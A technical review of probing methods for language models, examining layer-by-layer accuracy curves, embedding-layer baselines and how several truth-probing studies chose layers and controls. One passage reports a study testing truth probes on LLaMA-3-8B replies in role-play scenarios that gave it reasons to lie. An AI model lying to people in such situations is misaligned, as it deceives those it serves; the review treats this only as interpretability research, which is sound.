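# Layer-by-layer accuracy curves and embedding-layer baselines in probing language models

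## The accuracy curve and the argument built on it

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model holds internally. A researcher runs texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, through the model and records the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the model must hold information that correlates with the label in a form a simple classifier can use. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) dates perhaps the first such studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

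A researcher can train a separate probe for the same property on each layer of a model and plot accuracy against layer number to get an accuracy curve. The curve commonly starts low at the embedding layer, rises to a broad peak in the middle layers and declines towards the end. Many researchers treat the rise as evidence that the model computes the property, and that the probe is doing more than detecting words associated with it.

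### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

A language model first splits a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models would produce eight here, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding layer, or layer 0, which has one row per vocabulary item. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, with 3,072 entries in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The row for "Paris" is the same whether the sentence ends in "France" or "Japan". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) gives the example of "bear", where the animal and the verb share one vector although their meanings are unrelated.

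Transformer layers come next, 28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B. Each one has an attention step, in which a token's position takes in information from other positions (in models that generate text, only from earlier ones), and a feed-forward step, which processes every position separately. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds its output to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ), with h(0) = the embedding

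Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, and u(ℓ) is what layer ℓ adds to it. The running sum is the residual stream. At the "France" position, the vector after layer 12 is the embedding of "France" plus twelve additions. Any of these may bring in information about "Paris" from earlier in the sentence, or a fact about Paris and France stored in the model's weights.

A linear probe is a logistic regression on such a vector:

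p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p that the statement is true. The probe takes one vector, but a statement has several token positions, so the researcher must also choose how to get that vector. The two most common choices are the vector at the final token (last-token reading) and the average over all positions (mean pooling).

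### Drawing the curve and judging its height

To draw the accuracy curve for true and false statements about cities, a researcher labels a few thousand statements, sets some aside for testing, and runs all of them through the model, saving the vectors at layer 0 and after every transformer layer. The researcher then trains one probe per layer on the training statements and measures its accuracy on the test statements.

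Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did this with emotions instead of truth. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and mean-pooled the vectors at all 29 levels of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from the embedding layer through the early transformer layers, stayed near its peak from layer 8 to layer 17, with the highest value at layer 11, and then fell. The layer-11 probe was 63.6% accurate on the 800 held-out descriptions.

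An accuracy score has to be compared with a baseline, as Belinkov points out using an imaginary score of 87.8. The lowest baseline is chance level, the score of a classifier that ignores its input. Chance is 10% for ten equally common emotions and 50% for equal numbers of true and false statements, but if 80% of the statements are true, a classifier that always answers "true" gets 80%. A stricter baseline is a classifier that sees only the words. Bollepally and colleagues trained one on word counts, weighted so that common words matter less, and it reached 54.6%. The best layer reached 63.6%, so a classifier with no access to the model got about five sixths of the way from chance to the best layer's score. The remaining nine points still need explaining, and with 800 test items, the sampling error on a score like 63.6% is about three points either way.

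Researchers also plot AUROC instead of accuracy, and the two can disagree. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, normally p = 0.5, while AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which requires no cut-off. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.8, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. It labels all four "true", so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because it ranks both true statements above both false ones. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC whatever the balance of labels, and a score of 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

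### Where the comparison with layer 0 came from

The practice of fitting one linear probe per layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of test images. The error was 94% after the first block and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last.

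Their explanation matters for every later curve. A layer cannot add information about the input, because it receives only the previous layer's output, but it can rearrange the information so that a linear classifier can use it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the readable version but is useless to a reader without the key. So a rising curve means that the label gets easier to extract, and "computed" has to mean that in this literature.

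Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the categories their networks were trained to predict, so a rise in accuracy towards the output is unsurprising. Language researchers probe for labels they choose themselves, so they needed another point of reference, and in 2018 and 2019 they settled on word vectors that carry no context. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced the language model ELMo, contains an early form of the inference that, because adding ELMo's vectors to ordinary word vectors improved results, ELMo's vectors must encode something that word vectors lack. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) applied linear probes to each layer of several such models and used GloVe, a ready-made set of static word vectors, as the reference point. A linear model on GloVe scored an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 18.1% at labelling phrases.

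Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, numbered the embedding layer as layer 0 and reported its accuracy beside that of the two layers above it. They also calculated the highest accuracy it could reach. Without context, the best strategy is to give every word its most frequent tag, which on their data yields 89.9% for parts of speech and 71.6% for supertags, a much finer set of grammatical labels. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, trained "lexical baselines" on each model's own context-free embeddings to separate what context contributes from what the words alone predict.

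| Task | Study | Word vectors alone | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | Zhang and Bowman | 90.6 | 96.9 | 6.3 |
| Supertags | Zhang and Bowman | 72.0 | 93.1 | 21.1 |
| Part-of-speech tags | Tenney and colleagues | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Types of named entity | Tenney and colleagues | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Relations between two phrases | Tenney and colleagues | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

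The first two rows give accuracy, and their contextual score comes from the second layer of a recurrent language model. The other three give F1 for BERT-large, an early transformer, and their contextual score comes from a learned mixture of all its layers. A score of 96.9 means something different when the words alone give 88 than when they give 50, so researchers began routinely subtracting the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues later named this baselined probing and wrote it as Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B), the probe's performance on the representation under study minus its performance on the baseline. On an accuracy curve, this is the height at layer ℓ minus the height at layer 0. They named it in order to propose a replacement, conditional probing, which gives the probe the baseline and the representation together.

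### The argument, step by step

Researchers seldom write out in full the reasoning that leads from a rising accuracy curve to a claim about the model. This reasoning has four steps, and each depends on an unstated assumption.

1. **Layer 0 holds only word identity.** The model looks up every vector separately, before any token can affect another. (Some older models also add a vector for the token's position.) The unstated premise is that word identity amounts to little more than a name tag. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, as Li explains, so the row for "Paris" may already mark it as a city, and a European one. Zhang and Bowman's results show the effect. When they cut the tagged training data to 1%, a classifier on their best model's embeddings still scored 89.7% on parts of speech, against 81.8% for a table of each word's most frequent tag. Layer 0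 rules out combining tokens. It does not rule out knowledge about single ones.

2. **A probe that succeeds at layer 0 reads words.** With mean pooling this is a matter of algebra. The probe's score for a sentence is the average of w · e over its tokens, plus b, where e is a token's embedding; each word contributes a fixed amount whatever stands next to it. The step then assumes that such success is a lexical shortcut, a word pattern that happens to predict the label in this dataset. For some labels the words legitimately carry the property. A writer who reports being "so thankful" probably is grateful, and a probe that picks up the word has not gone wrong.

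3. **A probe that fails at layer 0 and succeeds in the middle layers reads something that the model computed.** City statements show this step at its best. Take two true statements, which pair Paris with France and Tokyo with Japan, and two false ones, which pair Paris with Japan and Tokyo with France. Let every word have a fixed score, and let the probe answer "true" when the city's score and the country's score together exceed some threshold c. For the true pair to come out right, the four scores must add up to more than 2c. For the false pair to come out right, the same four scores must add up to less than 2c. No choice of weights can do both, so if a mean-pooled linear probe sorts all four correctly at layer 12, some layer must have brought city and country together.

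This argument assumes that the layer-0 probe had access to the relevant words and still failed. Tenney and colleagues found a case where the probe lacked them. It had to name the relation between "burst" and "pressure" in a sentence about a burst caused by water pressure, but its input was only those two phrases, without the word "caused". When they gave the baseline a plain list of the sentence's words, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's advantage on that task. The same concern is stronger for probes that read only the last token, since the last token of the Paris statement is a full stop.

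The argument's second premise is that the probe in the middle layers has stopped relying on words. Words do become harder to recover there, but not impossible. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe identifies the token easily in the earliest layers, does worst around mid-depth, and partly recovers later. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes for a word's dictionary form began at 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in English models and declined with depth. In Turkish, accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian and Chinese it was still 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers.

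4. **What the model computed is the property on the label.** This is the conclusion that most papers want, and it assumes that nothing else the model computes goes along with the label in the dataset. *Where meaning lives* (2026) warns that linear probes may exploit correlations with unrelated lexical or distributional properties. For the Paris statement, how expected "France" is after "Paris" would be one candidate.

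Two further cautions apply to the whole argument. First, Belinkov stresses that a probe trains separately from the model, so the model's output need not depend on a property that the probe can read. Second, the probe itself affects the score. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because their results depend on their own abilities as well as their materials. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and they argued that this may be because word identity is easier to access in the first layer. Selectivity, their measure comparing accuracy on the real task with accuracy on one that a probe can only memorise, was higher for the second layer.

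### An implicit control

A control is a comparison that tests a rival explanation. The word-count line in Bollepally and colleagues' plot is a control for the possibility that the probe reads words. They labeled the line and reported its value beside the peak accuracy, so readers can see how much of the result the words account for.

Any curve that starts at layer 0 contains a similar comparison, whether or not the paper mentions it. The comparison is an implicit control if the paper does not present or test it as a control. A reader who sees a low first point fills in the four steps from memory and concludes that the words don't give the label away. But nobody has checked that the layer-0 probe could have scored high if the words did give it away, and without that check a low first point may reflect only how the researcher set up the probe. A high first point is easier to interpret because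 it shows that there is a word-level signal, though it doesn't show whether the middle layers add anything.

The comparison takes almost no extra work, because the embedding vectors come from the same model run as the vectors from the other layers. Anyone who runs or judges such a study still has to decide when the comparison is enough.

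## How truth and concept studies have used the curve since 2022

In 2022 Burns and colleagues published a way to find a "truth direction" inside a language model without labelled data, and a steady series of papers has since trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Most of these papers don't rely on the argument from the rising curve. Five papers show how the practice developed between 2023 and January 2026. Only one of them plots probe accuracy over the depth of the model, and none reports a score for the embedding layer. The other four used one layer or compared a few, and supported their claims with other evidence from those layers. How they chose those layers determines what a reader can learn about the other layers.

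### Picking the layer with the highest accuracy

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they wrote true sentences from a table of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by using the value from another row ("34"). For the sixth, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote both the facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. They ran the statements through two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, and recorded the vector at the final word. Their classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so it could pick up patterns a linear probe would miss. In the main experiment, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn.

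They trained classifiers only on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, leaving out the first half of each model. They reasoned that layers close to the input probably extract lower-level information, while the last layer mainly serves to predict the next word. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later test of the method, describes the aim as finding which layers best capture factuality.

For OPT, average accuracy on the held-out topics rose from 65.2% at layer 16 to 71.0% at layer 20, then fell to 64.5% at the last layer. For LLaMA-2, it fell steadily from 83.0% at layer 16 through 80.6%, 76.2% and 73.2% to 71.1% at the last layer. Layer 16 was the earliest layer tested, so the true peak for LLaMA-2 may come at an earlier layer. Accuracy in this model may well rise from the embedding layer to the middle layers, but the experiment did not test the layers before 16.

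The best layer also changed with the test data. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 statements, which three people labelled, and used them to test classifiers trained on all six topics. Layer 28 now did best, at 71.3% after they tuned the cut-off, against 65.9% for layer 20. They called this perplexing and had no explanation. They reported that the difference was statistically significant, but they had retrained each classifier 14 times on the same data, which measures how much the classifier varies and not how much the choice of statements matters. The tuned scores come from about 170 statements, so their sampling error is about seven points either way.

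A more general problem with reporting the best of many layers is that the best score includes some luck. Suppose that 28 layers all have a true accuracy of 60% and a researcher tests each on 800 statements. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 28 scores would be about 63%. Neighbouring layers tend to get the same statements wrong, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is always upward. Azaria and Mitchell printed the scores of all five layers, so readers can judge the inflation for themselves, which they can't do when a paper gives only the peak.

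### Finding the layer the model uses

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching to choose their layer in LLaMA-2-13B, without training a probe. Activation patching replaces one internal vector during a run and checks whether the model's answer changes.

1. They gave the model two solved examples and a third statement to judge, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and saved the vector at every token position and layer.
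2. They changed Toronto to Chicago, which makes the statement false, and ran the model again.
3. During this second run they replaced one vector, at one position and one layer, with the saved vector from the first run, and let the model finish.
4. They recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the model's answer. The higher this number, the more the replaced vector had pushed the answer towards "true".
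5. They repeated this for every position and layer.

Three groups of vectors mattered. They were on the city name, at the end of the prompt (where the model was about to answer), and on the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the vectors in this last group store whether the statement is true. They trained their probes for this model on the full stop at layer 15, the latest layer in the group.

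Patching shows that the model's answer depends on this vector, which probe accuracy can't show. But it doesn't measure how well a probe would do on any other layer, such as layer 1. The swapped vector also carries over everything that differs between Toronto and Chicago, which could include a loose association between a city and a country. At this stage, Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the vector represented truth, and they tested this afterwards.

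They examined other layers only by plotting the statements in two dimensions at successive layers of LLaMA-2-13B. They made the plots with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The plots were uninformative in early layers. True and false statements separated rapidly in early-middle layers, but later for statements joined by "and". They suggested that the model builds up its understanding in stages, from surface features to abstract concepts.

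That is close to the argument from a rising curve, but a plot of the two highest-variance directions is a weaker test than a probe, which can use any direction, including one with little variance. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found two directions in LLaMA-3-8B that separate true from false statements well but together account for only about 10% of the variance in the unprocessed vectors. So a PCA plot of an early layer can show no separation between true and false statements even when a linear probe can tell them apart.

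### Comparing the spread between and within classes

Bürger and colleagues chose their layer with a variance ratio. For each number in the vector, the researcher compares how far apart the true and false statements lie on average with how much the statements vary inside each class. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the calculation for coordinate j is:

B(j) = ((m⁺ − m⁻) / 2)², W(j) = (v⁺ + v⁻) / 2, ratio = B(j) / W(j)

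Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages of that coordinate over true and false statements, and v⁺ and v⁻ are its variances within each class. Averaging over all coordinates gives one score per layer, and they chose the layer with the highest score. This was layer 12 for LLaMA-3-8B, 13 for Mistral-7B, 14 for LLaMA-2-13B, 16 for Gemma-7B and about 20 for Gemma-2-27B. They then took the vector at the final token, following Marks and Tegmark's patching result.

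The variance ratio needs no training, and it avoids the luck involved in picking the best of many test scores on the same statements. But it measures each coordinate separately, while a probe combines them. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, t + n and n, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is noise with a variance of 100. The ratio is 1/100 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, which gives an average of only 0.005. Yet a linear probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first recovers t exactly and scores 100%. So a variance ratio near zero in the early layers does not show that a probe would fail there.

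Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used the same rule for Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked clearly at index 12. For Llama-2-7B, it peaked only for statements about Spanish translations, and they inferred from the otherwise flat ratio that this model may represent truth separately for each subject. They therefore used the ratio to study the model as well as to choose a layer.

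Azaria and Mitchell's results make that inference doubtful. On the same model, their classifier scored 92.2% on cities at layer 16, though its training data included no statements about cities. They used different statements and a non-linear classifier, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The ratio may also be low because Bao and colleagues pooled plain, negated and compound statements in each curve, however general the model's notion of truth is. A coordinate that is high for true plain statements and low for true negated ones cancels out in the averages.

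Bao and colleagues plotted the decoder layers, another name for transformer layers, and numbered them from 0. Point 0 on their plot is therefore the output of the first transformer layer, and point 12 is the output of the thirteenth, although elsewhere they use h(0) for the embeddings. Readers comparing papers have to check the numbering each time, because a curve that seems to start at the embedding layer may start after the first transformer layer.

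The rules choose similar layers. For LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, patching led to layer 15, and the variance ratio led to layer 14 in one paper and index 13 in the other. This agreement supports the choice of layer, but it has little bearing on how much the words alone reveal about the label. All of these rules pick the layer where truth is strongest or most used, and none measures how well a probe could already predict the label from the embedding layer.

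### The one full accuracy curve

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, come closest to the argument in the previous section. They studied how a model's representation of truth changes when the prompt includes a relevant passage, using four models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters and eight datasets covering fact-checked claims, films, law and general knowledge.

For each statement they wrote one prompt that told the model to support it and one that told the model to refute it. They labelled a completion true if it agreed with the facts. At every layer they took the vectors at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the vector for the false completion from the vector for the true one. They call the difference the truth vector. They computed it with and without the extra passage and measured the angle between the two truth vectors.

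In early layers the angle between the two vectors was close to 90 degrees, so they had almost nothing in common. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B it began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In the two smaller models it reached its minimum later, at layers 20 to 25. Adarsh and colleagues suggested that "truth" may have less meaning in early layers. To check this, they trained four kinds of probe on each layer, using 80% of the statements for training and 20% for testing. They reported that accuracy was usually low in early layers and peaked in the middle ones, which they took as consistent with earlier findings that intermediate layers hold richer semantic information.

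The argument here relies partly on low accuracy in the early layers, which would mean that the model does not yet represent truth there and would explain the right angle between the truth vectors. But the curve has no embedding-layer point. Adarsh and colleagues took their vectors after the feed-forward step of each layer, so the first point follows one full transformer layer. They also plot the scores without giving values in the text. In the main text they write that accuracy "often" peaks in the middle layers, but in the appendix they write that it peaks there for all models and datasets.

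Their design makes a low start likely whatever the model does, so the low early scores add little evidence. Each statement occurs once under each label, so its words alone don't predict the label. The instruction to support or refute helps only if a dataset has unequal numbers of true and false claims. Getting the label requires combining the statement with the instruction, so the later rise is fair evidence that the model combined them, as in the Paris and Tokyo example.

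Adarsh and colleagues interpret their result largely through a wider view of what middle layers do. They cite work that found factual recall, task recognition and semantic encoding in those layers. They also cite Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) and a study of sentiment for the finding that models represent many high-level concepts as directions in their vectors. Given this background, readers would expect a meaningful concept to peak in the middle layers, and they are less likely to ask how well a probe would do on the words alone.

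Adarsh and colleagues cite Azaria and Mitchell's paper as another case where accuracy peaks in the middle layers. That is right for OPT, where layer 20 beat layers 16 and 24, but for LLaMA-2 the scores only fall with depth. Azaria and Mitchell did not test the lower half of either model because they assumed it would be less useful. Readers who know the paper only through citations can mistake this choice of layers for a finding about where truth appears.

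### What each study plotted

The table sets the five side by side. "Index" marks a layer number that counts from 0.

| Study | Models and data | Vector read | Layer 0 plotted? | Early and peak scores | How they read the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b, LLaMA-2-7B; 6,084 statements on six topics | Final word | No; the lowest layer is 16 of 32 | OPT: 65.2% at layer 16, peak 71.0% at layer 20. LLaMA-2: peak 83.0% at layer 16, the lowest tried | Best layer depends on the model; they expected lower-level information near the input |
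| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters; cities, translations, number comparisons and others | Full stop | No accuracy curve; PCA pictures by layer | No scores by layer; probes at layer 15 in the 13B model | Possible progress from surface features to abstract concepts |
| Bürger and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B and five others; about 45,000 statements, some negated, compound or German | Final token | No accuracy curve; variance ratio only | AUROC 0.98 at layer 12 | Layer 12 separates the classes best; no claim about the rise |
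| Bao and colleagues | Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, 7 to 70 billion parameters; Bürger and colleagues' statements, then question answering | Final token | No accuracy curve; variance ratio, transformer layers only | AUROC 1.0 on animal statements at index 12 of Llama-3.1-8B | Peak gives the best layer; a flat ratio suggests topic-specific truth |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Four models, 3 to 12 billion parameters; eight datasets of claims | Last token of the prompt | No; the accuracy curve starts after the first transformer layer | Plotted without stated values: usually low early, peak in the middle | Truth has less meaning early; middle layers hold semantic information |

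Azaria and Mitchell, Bürger and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues (apart from their remark on Llama-2-7B) compare layers mainly to choose one. They don't claim that a rise in accuracy proves anything, so it would be unfair to fault them for not including an embedding-layer control. Adarsh and colleagues do use the curve as evidence about when truth becomes readable. Marks and Tegmark fall in between. They conclude that large models "compute and linearly represent the truth" of simple statements, and their pictures by layer fit that conclusion but aren't their main evidence for it.

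### Evidence that does not depend on the curve

Four of the five papers tested their probes on topics or kinds of statement that they had not used for training. Such transfer tests can partly substitute for a layer-0 control, because a probe that has learned which words go with true statements should fail when those words no longer occur. In the cleanest case, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" and their counterparts with "smaller", then tested them on statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'". Accuracy exceeded 95% in the two larger LLaMA-2 models with each of three probing methods. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so word associations learned from the first would be of little use on the second. However, the probes could still be detecting a different property that accompanies truth in both datasets, such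 as how likely the text is.

They had also chosen the words in each dataset carefully. For every city they wrote one true and one false statement, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a country with many cities in the list, such as China, would have appeared mostly in true statements, and a probe could have scored above chance by recognising the country's name.

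Bürger and colleagues used the test data furthest from their training data. They trained probes on short factual statements and tested them on replies that LLaMA-3-8B had given in role-play scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie, such as selling a house with termites. On 104 clear-cut replies, a probe designed to handle negated statements reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. On unseen topics, logistic regression was slightly more accurate, at 94.6% compared with 93.9%.

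Bao and colleagues took probes trained on simple statements and tested them on trivia, school-science and expert-level questions. In one demonstration, 55.3% of the answers they sampled from Llama-3.1-8B were correct. Among the answers the probe accepted, 64.1% were correct, a useful but modest gain that required discarding a fifth of the answers. For the transfer tests, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold, so the scores are more informative than the number of successes.

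Two of the studies included controls for what the classifier can do on its own. Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and repeated their probing of statements about animals. The AUROC of their four probes dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. With about 50 test statements, even 0.58 is within the range of chance. The control shows that the probes could not produce a truth signal from untrained vectors, but it does not separate what the trained embedding table holds from what the trained layers compute, because randomising the model destroys both.

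When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels, their classifier reached 62.5% on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it was doing more than memorising. They also trained the same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an early transformer model, and it averaged 54.3% on held-out topics, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is the closest any of the five papers comes to a word-level baseline, though it isn't one, because BERT combines words in context. On chemical elements, the classifier did no better with OPT's layer 16 than with BERT, scoring 56.45% on both.

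Interventions are the other main kind of evidence. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the vectors of false statements, and subtracted it from those of true ones, to test whether the model's true-or-false answer would change. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from logistic regression on plain and negated city statements scored 0.33 for turning false into true and 0.52 for the reverse. A mass-mean direction, which runs from the average false vector to the average true one, scored 0.85 and 0.97 with the same training data.

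The two probes were about equally accurate on the statements Marks and Tegmark used for this test. So a high point on an accuracy curve can come from a direction that the model hardly uses, and choosing a layer or probe by peak accuracy would not reveal this.

Adarsh and colleagues ran a similar test and counted how often the model's answer flipped. With the extra passage in the prompt, the answer flipped in every test case on all eight datasets for three of the four models. For the fourth, Qwen3-4B, the flip rate ranged from 11% to 100%. These are best-case results, from the most effective combination of layer and steering strength. Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues ran no interventions, and both name this as a limitation.

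## Reading the last token or the whole sentence

Four of the five truth studies above probed the vector at the last token of the text. In a model that generates text, only the last position can take in information from every token, so researchers treat its vector as a summary of the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text, gives this reason for the choice. The reason doesn't apply at layer 0, before any transformer layer has run. There, the vector at the last position is the row of the embedding table for a single token, and in many datasets that token is the same in every text.

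### A vector that never varies

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and "37 + 15 = 52." at every layer of four models. They read the last token of each statement, which is always a full stop, as they note in a footnote. At layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, all 1,594 of their city statements therefore have the same 4,096 numbers at that token.

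A probe computes w · h + b. If h is the same for every statement, the probe gives every statement the same score and therefore the same label. Its accuracy is the share of test statements with that label, normally the majority share, which is 50% when the labels are balanced. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every true statement ties with every false one and a tie counts as half. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training vector from each vector and leave out b. At layer 0 the vectors are identical, so subtracting their average leaves zero for every statement, and p = σ(0) = 0.5.

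The layer-0 probe at the full stop would score 50% whatever words the statements contained, even if every false statement included the word "banana". A low score at layer 0 is therefore no evidence that the words don't reveal the label.

Wrapping the statement in an instruction also makes the last token the same for every text. Some of the prompts Poulis and colleagues used ask whether a statement is correct and end in "Answer:", so their last token is always a colon. Chat models add formatting tokens that mark where the reply begins, and these are also the same for every text.

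When the token at the reading position varies, a layer-0 probe is a useful baseline, but it tests only what that token alone can predict. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens Qwen3-4B still had to write while it solved school maths problems. The current token changes throughout a solution, and some tokens might be more common near the end. The layer-0 probe did far worse than a probe on all layers together. The paper concludes only that the signal is not a property of the current token in isolation, which is all that a single-token baseline can support.

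In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and tested what each word's vector encodes about the other words, for example whether the subject is singular or plural. Their baseline, GloVe vectors, was guaranteed to perform at chance at both occurrences of "the". At the verb, present-tense forms would have given away the subject's number ("questions" for singular, "question" for plural), so they used only past-tense verbs for this task, and the baseline there fell to chance. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) similarly found, in a later set of tasks, that probes without context did well on the target word and performed at chance on the others.

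### Models that add position at the input

Some models add a second vector at the input, which marks the token's place in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GPT-2 and BERT among those that learn one such vector per position. In these models the layer-0 vector at the end of a text of n tokens is

h(0) = e(full stop) + p(n)

where e is the token's embedding and p(n) is the vector for position n. The full stop no longer has the same vector in every text, because p(n) depends on how long the text is. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) found that in models that generate text these vectors do encode absolute position. If false statements are longer than true ones, a layer-0 probe at the full stop can exploit the difference. It still has no access to the words.

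Llama, Qwen and Mistral models add no position information to the input embeddings. They use rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position, so the full stop has the same layer-0 vector whatever the sentence length. But information about length can reach the last position soon after layer 0. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a model with no position encoding can recover each token's absolute position, provided the text opens with a fixed start token. For example, if the last position averages over all n tokens, the start token makes up 1/n of the average, a share that shrinks as the text grows.

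The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and two other papers give evidence on whether trained models have them. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained models without positional encodings and probed each layer for the token's position. The probe did no better than a random baseline at the first layer, but the models became position-aware within four layers. By the middle layer, the probe predicted position about as well as in a model with learned position vectors. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that rotary models also carry traces of absolute position, and that one source is the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. A difference in length between the two classes can therefore produce an accuracy curve that starts at chance and rises, even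 in a model where the layer-0 probe could not have detected that difference.

### One averaging step brings the words to the full stop

The words themselves can reach the last position just as easily. In an attention step, the last position gives each token i a weight a(i). The weights are positive and add up to 1. The step then adds the weighted sum of the tokens' vectors, passed through a matrix M that the model learned in training:

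u = M · (a(1) e(1) + … + a(n) e(n))

Suppose that the weights are uniform, so that each is 1/n. This happens whenever the last position finds every token equally relevant. The sum is then the average embedding ē, and the vector at the full stop after this step is

h = e(n) + M ē

A linear probe on this vector computes

w · h + b = (w · e(n) + b) + w · M ē = c + v · ē

with c = w · e(n) + b and v = Mᵀw. Every text ends in the same token, so c is a constant. What remains, v · ē, is the score that a probe with weights v would give to the mean-pooled embeddings. After one averaging step, a last-token probe can do what a mean-pooled probe does at layer 0, as long as M does not erase the directions that the probe needs.

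A mean-pooled probe averages the scores of the single tokens, the form in which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes it. Collecting the tokens that are the same word turns it into a classifier on word counts:

v · ē = (1/n) × the sum over words k of count(k) × (v · e(k))

Here v · e(k) is the fixed score of word k. Text classifiers have used this structure for years. For example, fastText combines learned word vectors in a linear classifier, and Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that an equivalent classifier exists without a hidden layer.

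A linear probe on a vector with 4,096 entries cannot give an independent score to each of the 100,000 or more tokens in a modern vocabulary, so words with similar embeddings get similar scores. This has little effect on accuracy in practice. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019) describes a result in which the word vectors were random strings of +1 and −1. A linear classifier on texts compressed with these vectors did about as well as one on the original counts of words and word combinations. A pooled probe can therefore work even if the embeddings encode no meaning, as long as different words have different vectors. Bollepally and colleagues' word-count classifier scored 54.6% on emotions, and their probe on the mean-pooled embedding layer scored 54.5%, a difference of one description out of 800.

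Real attention is seldom uniform, but uneven weights need not change the conclusion. Take a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step, and suppose that its weight for a token depends only on which word the token is, say a high relevance r for "not" and a low one for "the". The weights are the relevances divided by their total. The probe answers "true" when c + v · (weighted average) is above zero, and multiplying both sides by the total, which is positive, gives an equivalent rule:

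answer "true" if the sum over tokens of r(i) × (v · e(i) + c) is above zero

(Here v again absorbs the matrix M.) Each word still has a fixed score, so the probe again decides like a word-count classifier, now with more weight on the words that the head attends to. Models also rescale each token's vector before the attention step, but the rescaling depends only on the token itself. Several heads with different weights, and the feed-forward step that follows, can go beyond this form, but a probe can score well without them on a dataset where the words alone predict the label.

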